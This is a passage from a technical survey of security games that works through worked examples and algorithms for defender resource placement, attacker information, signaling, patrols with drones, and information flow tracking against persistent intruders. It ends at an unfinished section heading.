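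Vaněk and colleagues measured Grande's error on 50 random networks with two machines and two targets, because the solver they compared it with could not handle much larger games. They defined the error as the difference between the defender's payoffs under the two methods, divided by the total value of all targets. The average error was below 10% with steps of 1% and below 5% with steps of 0.1%. With steps of 10%, errors ranged from almost nothing to 100%. The solver sometimes found only local optima. Grande was much faster than the solver, which needed over three minutes for three machines and three targets. Grande handled 20 machines and 4 targets in seconds, and 200 machines, 20 targets and 2,000 nodes in about 50 hours.

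### Exact solutions for linked targets

Some games with complements can still be solved exactly. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) considers attackers who hit several targets whose values depend on one another. In its example, the value of a network is the sum of the squared sizes of its connected parts, so an intact network of 20 nodes is worth 400. Removing either node 1 or node 2 alone lowers the value by 39, but removing both splits the network in half and lowers it by 238. Removing either node 3 or node 4 alone lowers the value by 75, and removing both lowers it by 142.

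A defender who can protect only one of these pairs and adds up the individual values will protect nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.34 instead of the correct 0.63. This raises the expected damage from 89 to 157.

Wang and Shroff restore an additive form by treating combinations as extra targets. If B(V) is the damage from losing the set V, the extra target U has the value

B^c(U) = Σ_{V ⊆ U} (−1)^{|U \ V|} × B(V),

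which they call its common utility. For nodes 1 and 2 this is 238 − 39 − 39 = 160, and for nodes 3 and 4 it is −8. The attacker's expected gain is the sum, over all combinations U, of B^c(U) times the probability that the attacker hits all of U and the probability that the defender protects none of it. The number of variables is then the number of combinations with a common utility other than 0. If the attacker can hit at most c targets, for a constant c, this number grows only polynomially.

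For zero-sum games of this kind, Wang and Shroff prove an equivalence like Xu's: a fast algorithm for the equilibrium exists if and only if one exists for the defender's best response to arbitrary weights on the combinations. Wang, Liu and Shroff (2017), in *Non-additive Security Games*, identify cases where the best response is easy:

| Common utilities of combinations | Exact best response |
|---|---|
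| All zero | Fast |
| Non-zero only within separate groups of about log n targets | Fast, by checking each group |
| Never positive, with c constant and no cap on protected targets | Fast, by minimising a submodular function |
| Arbitrary, with c at least 2 | NP-hard |

The third row relies on submodular functions being easier to minimise than to maximise. If losing a second target does less additional damage than losing the first, the damage is submodular in the set of unprotected targets, and fast algorithms can minimise it exactly. For the hard cases, Wang and colleagues drop all common utilities below a threshold, which changes the value of the game by at most 2^(c+1) times the threshold. On several kinds of network, including a 39-node Italian communication network, the problem split into groups small enough to check when they accepted a 10% error.

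They also allow costs on both sides and correctly reduce the Nash equilibrium to that of a zero-sum game. But they claim that the Stackelberg equilibria are the same. This is false when attacks have costs, because a defender who commits can then steer the attack, as in the detour example.

This approach does not replace EQUATOR on large road networks. An attack succeeds only if every road on the path is unguarded, so each path would become a separate combination. The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the number of roads on a path is not bounded by a constant.

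## What each side can observe, 2007 to 2018

Most of the games so far assume that the attacker knows the defender's mixed strategy exactly but can't see where the monitors are on a given day, and that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs. Between 2007 and 2018, researchers relaxed each of these assumptions. Some changes leave the defender's best response as easy to approximate as before, while others make monitors complements, so the payoff is no longer submodular.

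### Several types of attacker

Suppose the attacker in the small example is one of two equally likely types. One type takes R1 with probability 0.4 and R2 with probability 0.6, and the other takes R3 with probability 0.6 and R4 with probability 0.4. Averaged over the types, the attack probabilities are the original 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. A defender with one monitor who does not know the type should still watch c, where the monitor catches 60% of attacks by either type. A defender who knows the type can watch a or b accordingly and catch every attack.

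Learning the type is thus worth 0.4 catches per attack, so a defender might use resources to learn it. Palafox, Milzman and Lee model this as a two-stage game in which an uncertain player first divides resources for gathering information and then plays.

Not knowing the type costs the defender catches, but it does not make the best response harder to approximate. Let λ_θ be the probability of type θ and f_θ(S) the defender's payoff from placement S against that type. The expected payoff is

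f(S) = Σ_θ λ_θ × f_θ(S).

If every f_θ is submodular, then so is f, because multiplying each f_θ's diminishing-returns inequality by the nonnegative λ_θ and adding the results gives the same inequality for f. The same steps show that f is monotone if every f_θ is. Greedy selection therefore keeps its 63% guarantee for any number of types, even if they value targets differently or some are harder to detect. The proof fails for a defender who wants to do well against the worst type, because a minimum of submodular functions need not be submodular.

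This argument holds each type's strategy fixed. If every type observes the defender's mixed strategy and best-responds to it, the result is a Bayesian Stackelberg game. The zero-sum case can still be solved with a single linear program, which maximises Σ λ_θ v_θ, where v_θ is the defender's payoff on the route that type θ prefers. A solver that adds placements one at a time only has to find best responses to weighted averages of routes, and the defender's payoffs against these averages are submodular. In the example, the first type would always take R1 and the second R4, so one monitor catches at most half of the attacks.

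Conitzer and Sandholm showed in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard outside zero-sum games. *Signaling in Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, by Xu, Freeman and colleagues, cites a later result that no fast algorithm can achieve a non-trivial approximation ratio unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from the number of possible reactions. Conitzer and Sandholm's method solves one linear program per target when there is one attacker type, but with several types it needs one for every way of assigning a target to each type. For 8 terminals and 10 types, that is about a billion linear programs.

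DOBSS, the solver in the Los Angeles airport program, avoids this list. Praveen Paruchuri and colleagues presented it in 2008. It uses one variable q_θt for each type and target, equal to 1 if type θ attacks t and 0 otherwise, so 80 variables replace the billion combinations. Let A_θ(x, t) be the type's expected payoff from attacking t when the defender plays the mixed strategy x, V_θ the type's best payoff, and M a large number. The constraint

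0 ≤ V_θ − A_θ(x, t) ≤ M × (1 − q_θt)

then forces the chosen target to be a best response. The method works because the defender's payoff is a sum over types, and no type cares what another type would have done. The solver can discard many combinations without examining them, but its worst-case running time is still exponential.

### A few days of surveillance

Attackers also have incomplete information. Watching an airport takes time and risks arrest, so a real attacker may see only a few days of patrols. In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (2012), An, Kempe and colleagues modelled an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's strategy, observes τ placements, updates the belief by Bayes' rule and attacks the target that then looks best.

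In the simplest version, the attacker initially considers all N placements equally likely, and a number ν measures how firmly. After seeing placement A on o_A of the τ days, the attacker believes that the defender uses it with probability

(ν + 1 + o_A) / (N(ν + 1) + τ).

More observations by the attacker can help the defender. In a game with two targets worth 1 and 0.99, one guard, and ν = 0, an attacker with one observation goes to whichever target had no guard. The defender does best by guarding both about equally often and loses 0.497 on average, the same as against an attacker who knows the strategy. With two observations, the attacker sometimes sees each target guarded once, concludes that they are equally safe, and attacks the more valuable one. The defender can exploit this by guarding that target about 61% of the time, which reduces the loss to about 0.47.

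The set of protected targets can also shrink as the attacker makes more observations. With three targets worth 1.3, 1.3 and 1, the defender should guard the third about 16% of the time if the attacker makes two observations, but never if the attacker makes three, because no sequence of three observations would then lead to an attack on it.

To find the optimal strategy, An and colleagues work out which target the attacker would choose after each possible set of observations, then maximise the defender's average payoff over these sets. The probability of a set of τ observations is a polynomial of degree τ in the defender's probabilities, and multiplying it by the payoff on the day of the attack raises the degree to τ + 1. The problem is not convex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum. They tried a convex approximation, which was faster but gave much worse strategies.

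Submodularity does not solve this problem. The chance of catching the attacker on the day of the attack is still submodular in the placement, because the earlier observations affect only the attack probabilities. But the defender's mixed strategy also determines what the attacker is likely to have seen, so the strategy's payoff is no longer an average of the payoffs of single placements. The method must also consider every placement the attacker might see, which is impractical with 10 monitors on 100 sites.

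An and colleagues tested the model on random games with five targets, one guard and payoffs between −100 and 100. The table shows how much the defender loses by assuming the wrong number of observations:

| True number of observations | Defender assumes 1 | Assumes 5 | Assumes 10 | Assumes perfect surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

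Overestimating the number of observations the attacker makes hurts the defender less than underestimating it. Assuming perfect surveillance is usually worse than using a wrong estimate, but expecting one observation when the attacker makes ten is even worse.

These losses probably overstate the value of the method. The experiments used ν = 10 by default, which gives the attacker's initial belief the weight of 55 observations, so even ten days of surveillance barely change it. The defender also knows this belief exactly and can exploit it. The method's advantage was smaller when the attacker's initial belief was based on the equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

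In *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources*, Zhang, Zheng and Shroff (2015) study the opposite case in computer networks, where the intruder sees every defensive move and the defender sees no attacks.

### When part of the placement leaks

A coin toss between a and b works only if the attacker does not know the result. An attacker who learns whether the monitor is at a can always escape, whatever strategy the defender uses with one monitor, because R4 is open when the monitor is at a and R1 is open when it is not. Learning whether the monitor is at c would not help the attacker, because under the coin toss the defender never watches c.

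*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) analyses leaks about which targets are guarded, in zero-sum games where k guards can protect any k of n targets. In one version, there is a known probability p_i that the attacker learns whether target i has a guard. In the other, the attacker chooses which target to inspect and succeeds with a known probability.

Their example has four targets and two guards. The defender gets 1 for stopping an attack on target 1 or 2 and −2 for missing one, compared with 2 and −1 for targets 3 and 4. Without leaks, the defender should protect the first two targets with probability 2/3 each and the others with probability 1/3 each, for a payoff of 0. If target 1 always leaks, the way the defender combines the guards matters:

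| Mixed strategy | Payoff without leak | Payoff if target 1 leaks |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} with probability 2/3, {3, 4} with 1/3 | 0 | −4/3 |
| {1, 2} with 10/27, {3, 4} with 1/27, each other pair with 4/27 | 0 | −8/9 |
| {1, 2} with 5/9, {1, 3} with 2/9, {1, 4} with 2/9 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The first two strategies protect every target equally often, but the first is worse because an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are open. The last strategy is optimal against the leak. It always protects target 1, so the attacker learns nothing from looking there.

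The defender must therefore choose probabilities for pairs of targets as well as for single targets. Let x_ij be the probability that the defender protects both i and j, let x_ii be the probability of protecting i, and let r_j and c_j be the defender's payoffs when an attack on j fails or succeeds. If target i leaks, the defender's payoff is u_i + v_i, where

- u_i = min over j of c_j × x_ii + (r_j − c_j) × x_ij, and
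- v_i = min over j of c_j × (1 − x_ii) + (r_j − c_j) × (x_jj − x_ij).

The first term covers days when the attacker finds a guard at i, and the second covers days when the attacker finds none. If no target leaks, the payoff is the usual minimum over targets, u. A linear program maximises p_0 × u + Σ_i p_i × (u_i + v_i), where p_0 is the probability of no leak.

This program has only about n² pair variables, but their values must come from some mix of placements, and Xu and colleagues proved that optimising over these mixes is NP-hard. The defender's best response now chooses k targets to maximise the sum of weights over the pairs among them. If the weights are 1 for pairs joined by an edge in a graph and 0 otherwise, this is the problem of finding the k points with the most edges between them, which is NP-hard. Without leaks, the defender would pick the k targets with the largest weights.

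Positive pair weights make targets complements, so the 63% guarantee for greedy selection does not apply. If only the pair {1, 2} has a positive weight, protecting either target alone gains nothing, so greedy selection gives neither target priority in its first step.

The problem can still be solved exactly if only a few targets can leak. For each subset of those targets, the algorithm assumes that the defender protects that subset and no other leaky targets. This fixes the value of every non-leaky target, and the algorithm fills the remaining places with the most valuable of these. With five leaky targets, there are at most 32 subsets to check.

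For the general case, Xu and colleagues suggest drawing the k targets one at a time, with probabilities proportional to their coverage in the game without leaks. If every target is equally likely to leak and payoffs are shifted so that none is negative, this achieves at least

(k − 2)/(k − 1) − 1/e

of the optimal payoff minus a correction for leaks from unprotected targets. With ten guards, the ratio is 52%.

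They also tested two methods that keep the coverage probabilities of the game without leaks but spread them over many more placements. A leak from a single target greatly reduced a conventional defender's payoff, both on airport data and in random games with 20 targets and 10 guards. The optimal strategy reduced this loss by about half in the random games and by about a third on the airport data. It took around three minutes per random game, while the other methods took seconds. When any target could leak, the two spreading methods were almost optimal.

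### Making placements harder to guess

One of these methods uses the mixed strategy with the highest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a random choice is, among those with the required coverage probabilities. It gives each target i a weight α_i and selects each placement with probability proportional to the product of its targets' weights. To draw a placement without listing them all, the algorithm computes T(i, j), the total weight of all ways to choose i of the first j targets, from

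T(i, j) = T(i, j − 1) + α_j × T(i − 1, j − 1).

The first term counts the choices without target j, and the second counts those with it. The algorithm then goes through the targets in reverse order and includes each with the probability given by these totals.

*Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization* (Xu, Dughmi and colleagues, 2017) argues that a defender can reduce the information in a leak but never remove it. If the number of protected targets is fixed, a guard at one target leaves one fewer for the others. Learning whether a target has a guard therefore changes the odds elsewhere, unless that target always or never has one.

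The leak can reveal much more when guards follow routes. In one example, two rangers patrol four areas in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, and the defender chooses at random among three patrol plans. A poacher who checks a single area in the morning can always find an unprotected area in the afternoon. Conventional solvers tend to produce such strategies because they limit the number of plans to save computing time.

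The defender can maximise entropy without knowing what will leak. Xu and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, because in their experiments a strategy designed for the wrong leak could be worse than ignoring leaks. An attacker could also spread false rumours about a leak to draw guards away from the real target. The method also scales better than modelling every observation. A game with nine areas, nine time steps and two patrollers was far too large for existing solvers of sequential games, but the entropy method took a few seconds.

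The method can be much worse than optimal if the defender knows where the leak is. In the four-target example, the strategy with the highest entropy has a payoff of −0.91 when target 1 leaks, compared with −1/3 for the optimal strategy. With a single monitor, the method does not help, because the coverage probabilities then leave no choice about how to combine sites.

Computing the strategy can also be hard. Xu and colleagues show that a fast algorithm exists for sampling these placements if and only if one exists for computing a weighted count of the permitted placements. For general patrol routes, this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

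### The case for secrecy

The defender often also has private information about the targets or the day's placement. In 2007, the political scientist Robert Powell studied defenders who know better than the attacker which targets are vulnerable. In *Information as a Double-Edged Sword in Strategic Interactions*, Xu (2018) summarises the main concern, that extra protection at a target may help the attacker infer its importance.

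Suppose a defender has one guard and two depots that look alike. An attack on the weak depot succeeds with probability 0.9 and one on the strong depot with probability 0.2, and a guard lowers either figure by 0.1. The attacker knows the defender's policy but not which depot is weak:

| Policy | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Guard the weak depot openly | 0.80 |
| Guard a random depot openly | 0.55 |
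| Guard the weak depot secretly | 0.50 |

Posting a guard openly at the weak depot lowers an attack's chance of success there by 0.1, but it also lets the attacker see that the strong depot is unguarded. Placing the guard at random is better, even though the guard then protects the strong depot half of the time.

This game is zero-sum, and in such games the defender never gains by releasing information. Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues (2015) give a short proof in *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security*. The attacker can ignore any message and still secure the value of the game, so no message can improve the defender's payoff.

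### Warnings that deter attacks

When both sides want to avoid some attacks, a well-chosen message can help the defender. In an example by Rabinovich and colleagues, two rhinos graze on separate pastures, both in the lowlands on some days and both in the mountains on others. Each area has two pastures. A ranger who knows where the rhinos are guards one of the four pastures. If the poacher finds a rhino on an unguarded pasture, the poacher gains 2 and the ranger loses 10. The poacher loses 1 if a pasture with a rhino is guarded, and 0.5 if the pasture is empty.

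Suppose the rhinos are in the lowlands on 51% of days and in the mountains on the rest. If the ranger says nothing and guards one of the two occupied pastures at random, a trip to the lowlands is worth 0.51 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 0.5 = 0.01 to the poacher, so the poacher goes and the ranger loses 2.55 on average. The ranger can instead reveal the rhinos' location on some of the lowland days, amounting to 2% of all days, and send the same uninformative message on all other days. After that message, lowlands and mountains are equally likely, so a trip is worth nothing and the poacher stays home. The poacher still attacks on the days when the ranger reveals the location, and the ranger loses 5 on average on those days, so the expected loss over all days falls to 0.10. The relative improvement grows without limit as the split between lowlands and mountains approaches even.

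Sending messages helps the defender here only because the defender has private information about the targets. If the defender's only secret is the day's placement, and a single type of attacker hears the message before choosing a target, the defender can do no better than to stay silent, even when the game is not zero-sum. Each message gives the attacker a belief about the placement that the defender could also have created by committing to a different mixed strategy, so neither a single message nor an average over messages can do better than the best commitment.

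This changes when the attacker goes to a target before receiving a message, as in *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015). The message is about that target only, and it is too late to switch, so the attacker can only attack or give up.

Xu's thesis illustrates this with a metro operator that has ten inspectors for 50 stations. Catching a fare evader is worth 2 to the operator and −6 to the evader, while missing one is worth −2 to the operator and 2 to the evader. If the passenger buys a ticket, both get 0. Each station has an inspector 20% of the time, so evasion is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 to the passenger and −1.2 to the operator.

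Now the operator puts up a warning sign whenever inspectors are present, and three quarters of the time when they are not. Passengers see the sign 80% of the time, and inspectors are present in a quarter of those cases. Evasion is then worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 6 = 0, so a passenger who breaks ties in the operator's favour buys a ticket. (A slightly smaller share of false warnings removes the tie.) The other 20% of the time there is no sign, and the passenger evades the fare safely. The operator's payoff rises to −0.4, while the passenger's remains 0.4.

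The operator has to stick to this policy. If it put up the sign every day, it would fool a few passengers at first, but the rest would soon learn to ignore the sign.

Xu and colleagues give an exact condition for when such messages help. Let D_c and D_u be the defender's payoffs when the target is covered and uncovered, A_c and A_u the attacker's, and E the attacker's expected payoff from attacking without a message. Messages help if and only if

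E × (D_c × A_u − A_c × D_u) < 0.

In the metro example, the left side is 0.4 × (4 − 12) = −3.2. In a zero-sum game, the bracket is 0. If E is positive, messages help when an undetected attack hurts the defender a lot relative to the attacker's gain, and catching the attacker helps the defender little relative to the attacker's loss. In that case, the message should discourage the attack. If E is negative and the bracket is positive, the defender benefits from encouraging an attacker who would otherwise stay away, as with a decoy server whose owner mainly wants to catch intruders.

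Each of these messages concerns a single target. With the policy and the attacker's reactions fixed, the defender's payoff is therefore still a weighted sum of coverage probabilities, so the messages do not create complements.

### Different messages for different attackers

Messages can also help before the attacker has chosen a target if the defender can address each type separately, for example through signs at different stations. Xu, Freeman and colleagues illustrate this with an established firm that wants to keep a start-up out of its market. The start-up makes product 1 with probability 0.55 and product 2 with probability 0.45, and the established firm has only one research team. If the start-up makes product 1, it stays out when it believes there is at least a 2/3 chance that the team is working on the same product. The threshold for product 2 is 1/2.

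The firm cannot reach both thresholds with one team, so without messages it keeps out only the maker of product 1, for a success rate of 55%. If it can see which product the start-up makes, it should assign the team to each product half of the time. It tells a maker of product 2 nothing, which is enough to keep it out. A maker of product 1 receives a warning whenever the team is on product 1 and half of the time otherwise, and so stays out three times in four. The success rate is

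0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.8625.

Xu and colleagues report 0.875, but their calculation wrongly treats the two types as equally likely. The same error affects their success rate for a policy designed for a firm that must ask the start-up for its type and give it a reason to answer truthfully. That policy succeeds 77.7% of the time, not the 77.3% they report.

Messages also make the computation easier. When both sides have a short list of strategies, finding the best mixed strategy without messages is NP-hard, but a polynomial-size linear program can find the best mixed strategy and messages together. Its variables are the joint probabilities of each action and message for each type, and its constraints ensure that following the recommendation is in that type's interest.

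This advantage disappears in security games, where the number of placements is exponential. Finding the optimal policy is NP-hard even if each type is interested in at most four targets, and the defender's best-response problem is NP-hard even when each type is interested in two. The best-response objective takes the value of the better of two recommendations for each type and sums these values over all types. Taking the maximum can make the two targets complements.

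Metro fare evasion is an exception with a fast algorithm. Each passenger considers only their own station and the option of buying a ticket, so each message needs to cover only one station. The optimal policy is also fast to compute when the defender has private information about the targets and there is only one type of attacker, as long as the defender's best response is too.

### Patrollers and drones

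*Strategic Coordination of Human Patrollers and Mobile Sensors with Signaling* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) presents the last of these models, in which the defender sends messages through drones. A drone cannot stop a poacher, but it can call a patroller from a neighbouring area. The poacher can see the drone and decide whether to go on.

Their example has eight equally valuable areas in a ring and one patroller. Catching the poacher gives the defender 1 and the poacher −1, while a successful attack gives the defender −5 and the poacher 1.25. If the patroller picks an area at random, the defender's expected payoff is −4.25. Adding four drones, one in each of the two nearest areas on either side of the patroller, raises it to −2.75. A poacher who sees a drone knows that the patroller is next door half of the time, but attacking still has a positive expected payoff of 0.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 ×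 1 = 0.125.

The drones can deter most of these attacks by sounding an alarm whenever the patroller is next door and 80% of the time when the patroller is not. After an alarm, the patroller is next door with probability 5/9, so attacking is worth 0 to the poacher, who leaves. The defender's overall payoff rises to −2.

Placing patrollers and drones optimally is NP-hard even in zero-sum games. Suppose the defender has k patrollers and just enough drones for all the other areas. The defender can stop every attack with certainty only if there are k areas such that every other area borders at least one of them. Deciding whether such a set of areas exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

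The best response is not submodular either. For example, suppose four areas form two separate pairs of neighbours, s and x, and t and y, and the defender has one drone and wants to protect as many areas as possible. With a patroller at s and the drone at x, two areas are safe. Adding a patroller at x doesn't help, because the drone is useless in the other pair, which has no patroller. But if there is already a patroller at t as well, adding one at x lets the drone move to y and raises the number of safe areas from three to four, so patrollers at x and t are complements.

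Xu and colleagues recover a guarantee for zero-sum games by replacing the payoff f(T) of a set of patrollers T with an upper bound, g(T). To compute g, they find the best places for drones while also allowing them in areas that already have a patroller. This removes the conflict in the example and makes g monotone and submodular. Since f(T) ≤ g(T) ≤ 2f(T), greedy selection with g achieves at least (1 − 1/e)/2, or about 32%, of the best possible f. The proof requires a patroller to be worth at least as much as a drone in the same area, which is true in zero-sum games but not in general.

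In random tests of the best-response problem, this greedy method came close to the exact optimum and was much faster on large cases. The full solver handled zero-sum games with 80 to 100 areas within ten minutes. With a fixed budget, replacing some patrollers with drones improved the defender's payoff even when a patroller cost only as much as three drones. However, a defender with many drones and very few patrollers did badly. The additional benefit from alarms shrank as the game approached zero-sum.

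## The flow-tracking game of 2018

Most of the models above add one complication at a time, such as the resources spent on monitoring or an attacker who cannot see where the monitors are that day. In 2018, Moothedath and colleagues combined several such complications in a game between a computer intruder and a program that tracks data through the system under attack. Only the defender spends resources, each side knows something the other does not, and the defender's algorithm relies on diminishing returns. The journal version followed in 2020.

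### Tags, traps and rules

The game models advanced persistent threats, skilled groups that stay hidden in a system for a long time to steal data or sabotage equipment. Sahabandu (2023), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Detecting Advanced Persistent Threats*, gives Stuxnet as an example. He explains that ordinary defences, which look for known malware or unusual behaviour, miss such attacks because the intruders tailor each one to the victim and keep their data traffic similar to that of normal programs.

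The intruders still have to move data, and dynamic information flow tracking follows that movement. The tracker attaches a tag of one or more extra bits to data from sources that an intruder could exploit, such as a network connection. If a program combines tagged and untagged data, the output carries the tag too. At inspection points called traps, the tracker checks tagged data against security rules. In this model, each rule concerns both where the data entered the system and where it is now. A rule might forbid data that came in through the web browser from reaching the payroll file. If the data breaks a rule, the tracker stops the operation and can follow the tag back to the entry point.

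Sahabandu cites a finding that tagging everything can slow a system down by a factor of 2 to 20. Most tagged data is harmless but still takes up memory and can cause false alarms. The defender therefore has to choose what to tag, where to set traps and which rules to check there.

These choices refer to an information flow graph, which the defender builds from system logs. Each process, file or network connection is a node, and an edge from one node to another means that information has passed from the first to the second. An attack is a path through this graph, and the nodes are the possible monitoring sites.

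### Two earlier versions

*DIFT Games* (Sahabandu, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) presented the first mathematical model of this contest. The trap locations are fixed in advance, and the defender chooses only where to start tagging. The tag then travels with the data, and the defender catches the intruder if tagged data reaches a trap.

Consider a node where an untagged intruder could continue safely but a tagged one would run into a trap. Let the attacker's payoffs be β_A > 0 for success and α_A < 0 for being caught, let the defender's be β_D < 0 and α_D > 0 in the same two cases, and let tagging at this node cost c. In equilibrium,

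- the defender tags with probability β_A/(β_A − α_A), and
- the attacker continues with probability c/(α_D − β_D) and otherwise gives up.

The first probability makes the attacker indifferent between continuing and giving up, and the second makes the defender indifferent between tagging and not tagging. If c is larger than α_D − β_D, the defender never tags at this node.

Sahabandu describes a test on a 12-node graph from a recorded attack, in which the intruder wants to take over a program that captures the victim's screen. Success and capture are worth 10 and −10 to the attacker, and the reverse to the defender. Tagging a node costs 400 times its share of the traffic, so it is never worthwhile at nodes with more than 5% of the traffic. The defender tags quieter nodes half of the time instead:

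| Nodes with traps | Nodes with tags | Defender's payoff, summed over starting nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 10 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 8, 9 | −62.4 |
| 4, 6, 10 | 5, 6, 8, 9 | −69.7 |
| 2, 4, 10 | 2, 8, 9 | −77.0 |
| 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 6 | −95.8 |

These payoffs must be sums, though Sahabandu calls them averages, because other results in the same series are lower than any single outcome could be. The last row has four traps but a worse payoff than either row with three, so the position of the traps matters more than their number. When Sahabandu raised the attacker's reward and the defender's loss to 500, tagging became worthwhile even at busy nodes, and the defender tagged at the traps 98% of the time.

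A second paper in 2018 extended the model to attacks with several stages but again fixed the traps in advance. Moothedath and colleagues then let the defender choose the tags, the traps and the rules.

### What each side does and knows

Let N be the number of nodes. At each node, the defender decides whether to tag, whether to set a trap, and which of up to N rules to check. A mixed strategy therefore needs 2 + N probabilities per node, or 960 in total for a graph with 30 nodes.

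The attacker enters at one of several vulnerable nodes and moves along the edges. An attack has M stages, each with its own set of destinations, and the attacker must reach a destination in each stage before going on to the next. For instance, an intruder breaking into a bank account may need the login name first and then the password. The attacker can give up at any point.

Both sides know the graph. The defender also knows where the tags and traps are and which rules are in use, but not which stage the attack has reached. The attacker knows the stage but cannot see the tags, traps or rules.

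The defender's probabilities therefore cannot depend on the stage. If a file matters only in the last stage, the defender has to spend resources watching it in the earlier stages too. The attacker can behave differently at the same node in different stages. Moothedath and colleagues assume that neither side's choices depend on anything else in the history of the game, because both sides act through low-level processes with little memory.

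### The two payoffs

Let x_i be the probability that the defender tags node i, y_i the probability of a trap there, and z_ir the probability that the defender checks rule r there. The payoffs are

U_D = Σ_i (x_i C_i + y_i W_i + Σ_r z_ir γ_r) + Σ_j (T_j α_D + R_j β_D,j)

for the defender and

U_A = Σ_j (T_j α_A + R_j β_A,j)

for the attacker, where i runs over nodes, r over rules and j over stages. The terms are:

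- C_i and W_i, both negative, are the costs of a tag and a trap at node i. Each is a fixed cost multiplied by the node's average traffic.
- γ_r, also negative, is the cost of checking rule r.
- T_j is the probability that the defender catches the attacker in stage j. A catch is worth α_D > 0 to the defender and α_A < 0 to the attacker.
- R_j is the probability that the attacker reaches a destination of stage j. This is worth β_A,j > 0 to the attacker and β_D,j < 0 to the defender.

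The rewards add up, so an attacker who completes two stages and then leaves gets β_A,1 + β_A,2. In the paper's list of possible outcomes, an attacker who is caught gets only the penalty, so R_j counts only attacks that the defender never detects.

The defender incurs the costs in the first sum whether or not an attack takes place, because nearly all the traffic is harmless. The attacker's payoff has no such costs, so the two payoffs do not generally add up to zero.

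The chance of a catch at node i is

d_i = x_i × y_i × ∏_r z_ir.

The same node must therefore have a tag, a trap and the necessary rules. This differs from *DIFT Games*, where a flow tagged at one node can be caught at a later trap. The attacker escapes along a path with probability ∏(1 − d_i), where the product is over the nodes on the path.

### Best responses

Against a fixed defender strategy, the attacker wants the path with the best combination of reward and risk. Moothedath and colleagues reduce this to a shortest-path problem, where each edge's length is the probability d_i of being caught at the node it leads to. The exact length would be −ln(1 − d_i), which Sahabandu uses. The attacker must complete the stages in order, so the search can use one copy of the graph per stage and link each copy to the next only at the earlier stage's destinations. For 30 nodes and four stages, that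 makes 120 nodes, plus the starting point. The search finds the safest path to each destination, and the attacker picks the one with the highest expected payoff.

To find the defender's best response, Moothedath and colleagues divide each probability into small steps. With ten steps, for example, each node has ten tagging items, and choosing three of them means tagging the node 30% of the time. The defender's strategy is then a set of items, and the payoff is a function of that set.

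They then argue that this function is submodular. The costs are modular, so they do not affect this. For the rest, suppose the attacker takes a path whose final destination is worth β_D to the defender, and the defender catches the attacker with probability g. The defender's expected payoff from the attack is

g α_D + (1 − g) β_D = β_D + g (α_D − β_D).

Since α_D − β_D is positive, the payoff is submodular if g is, and Moothedath and colleagues give a proof that g is. They conclude that double greedy finds a strategy worth at least half the optimum. The number of payoff evaluations is proportional to the number of items, and 30 nodes with ten steps per probability give 9,600 items. The guarantee of half the optimum is open to doubt because a tag is useless without a trap and the payoff can be negative.

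### One stage: the cheapest cut

For attacks with a single stage, Moothedath and colleagues describe the Nash equilibrium with a minimum cut, which here is the lowest-cost set of nodes that every attack must pass through. They split each node into two halves and join the halves with an edge whose capacity is the cost of a tag and a trap at that node. All other edges have unlimited capacity, so a minimum cut consists only of these node edges. The calculation omits the costs of rules because they are the same at every node.

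Their theorem states that, in equilibrium, the defender tags and traps the nodes of a minimum cut with equal probability, and every path the attacker uses passes exactly one of them. The argument has three steps:

1. Every path that the attacker uses must carry the same risk, because otherwise the attacker would switch to the safer ones.
2. If the risk is the same on every path, paying for inspections at two nodes on the same path is wasteful.
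3. The cheapest way to inspect every path once is a minimum cut.

The four routes of the small example can serve as an information flow graph. The intruder enters at node a or b. From a, R1 goes straight to the target file and R2 goes through c. From b, R3 goes through c and R4 goes straight to the file. Suppose that rules are free and that the defender always combines a tag with a trap, which costs 10 at a, 15 at b, 5 at c and 60 at the file. Blocking every route requires inspecting either the file or both a and b, so the minimum cut is {a, b}, at a cost of 25. Node c has the lowest cost but is not in the cut, because R1 and R4 avoid it.

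Now suppose a catch is worth 60 to the defender and −70 to the attacker, and a successful attack is worth −40 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. In equilibrium, the defender inspects a and b 30% of the time each. The attacker takes R1 with probability 10% and R4 with probability 15%, and otherwise stays away.

Neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. An attack on either route is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 70 = 0 to the attacker, the same as staying away. The defender gains 100 by catching an attack instead of missing it, so inspecting a gains 0.10 × 100 = 10 and inspecting b gains 15, each exactly equal to the cost of that inspection. Inspecting the file would gain at most 25 and cost 60, and inspecting c would gain nothing because no attack passes through it. The attacker could sometimes use R2 or R3 as well, but only if attacks through c remain too rare to justify the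 cost of inspecting it.

The defender's inspection rate depends only on the attacker's payoffs, and the attack rate depends on the defender's costs. If tags and traps cost twice as much, the defender would still inspect a and b 30% of the time, but the attack rate would double from 25% to 50%. If the cut cost more than 100, the defender would stop inspecting and the attacker would always attack, a case that Sahabandu excludes by assumption.

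Washburn and Wood's inspector also randomises over a minimum cut, but the capacities in that game depend on each checkpoint's probability of detecting the evader rather than on the cost of each inspection, as they do here.

### Several stages: local correlated equilibrium

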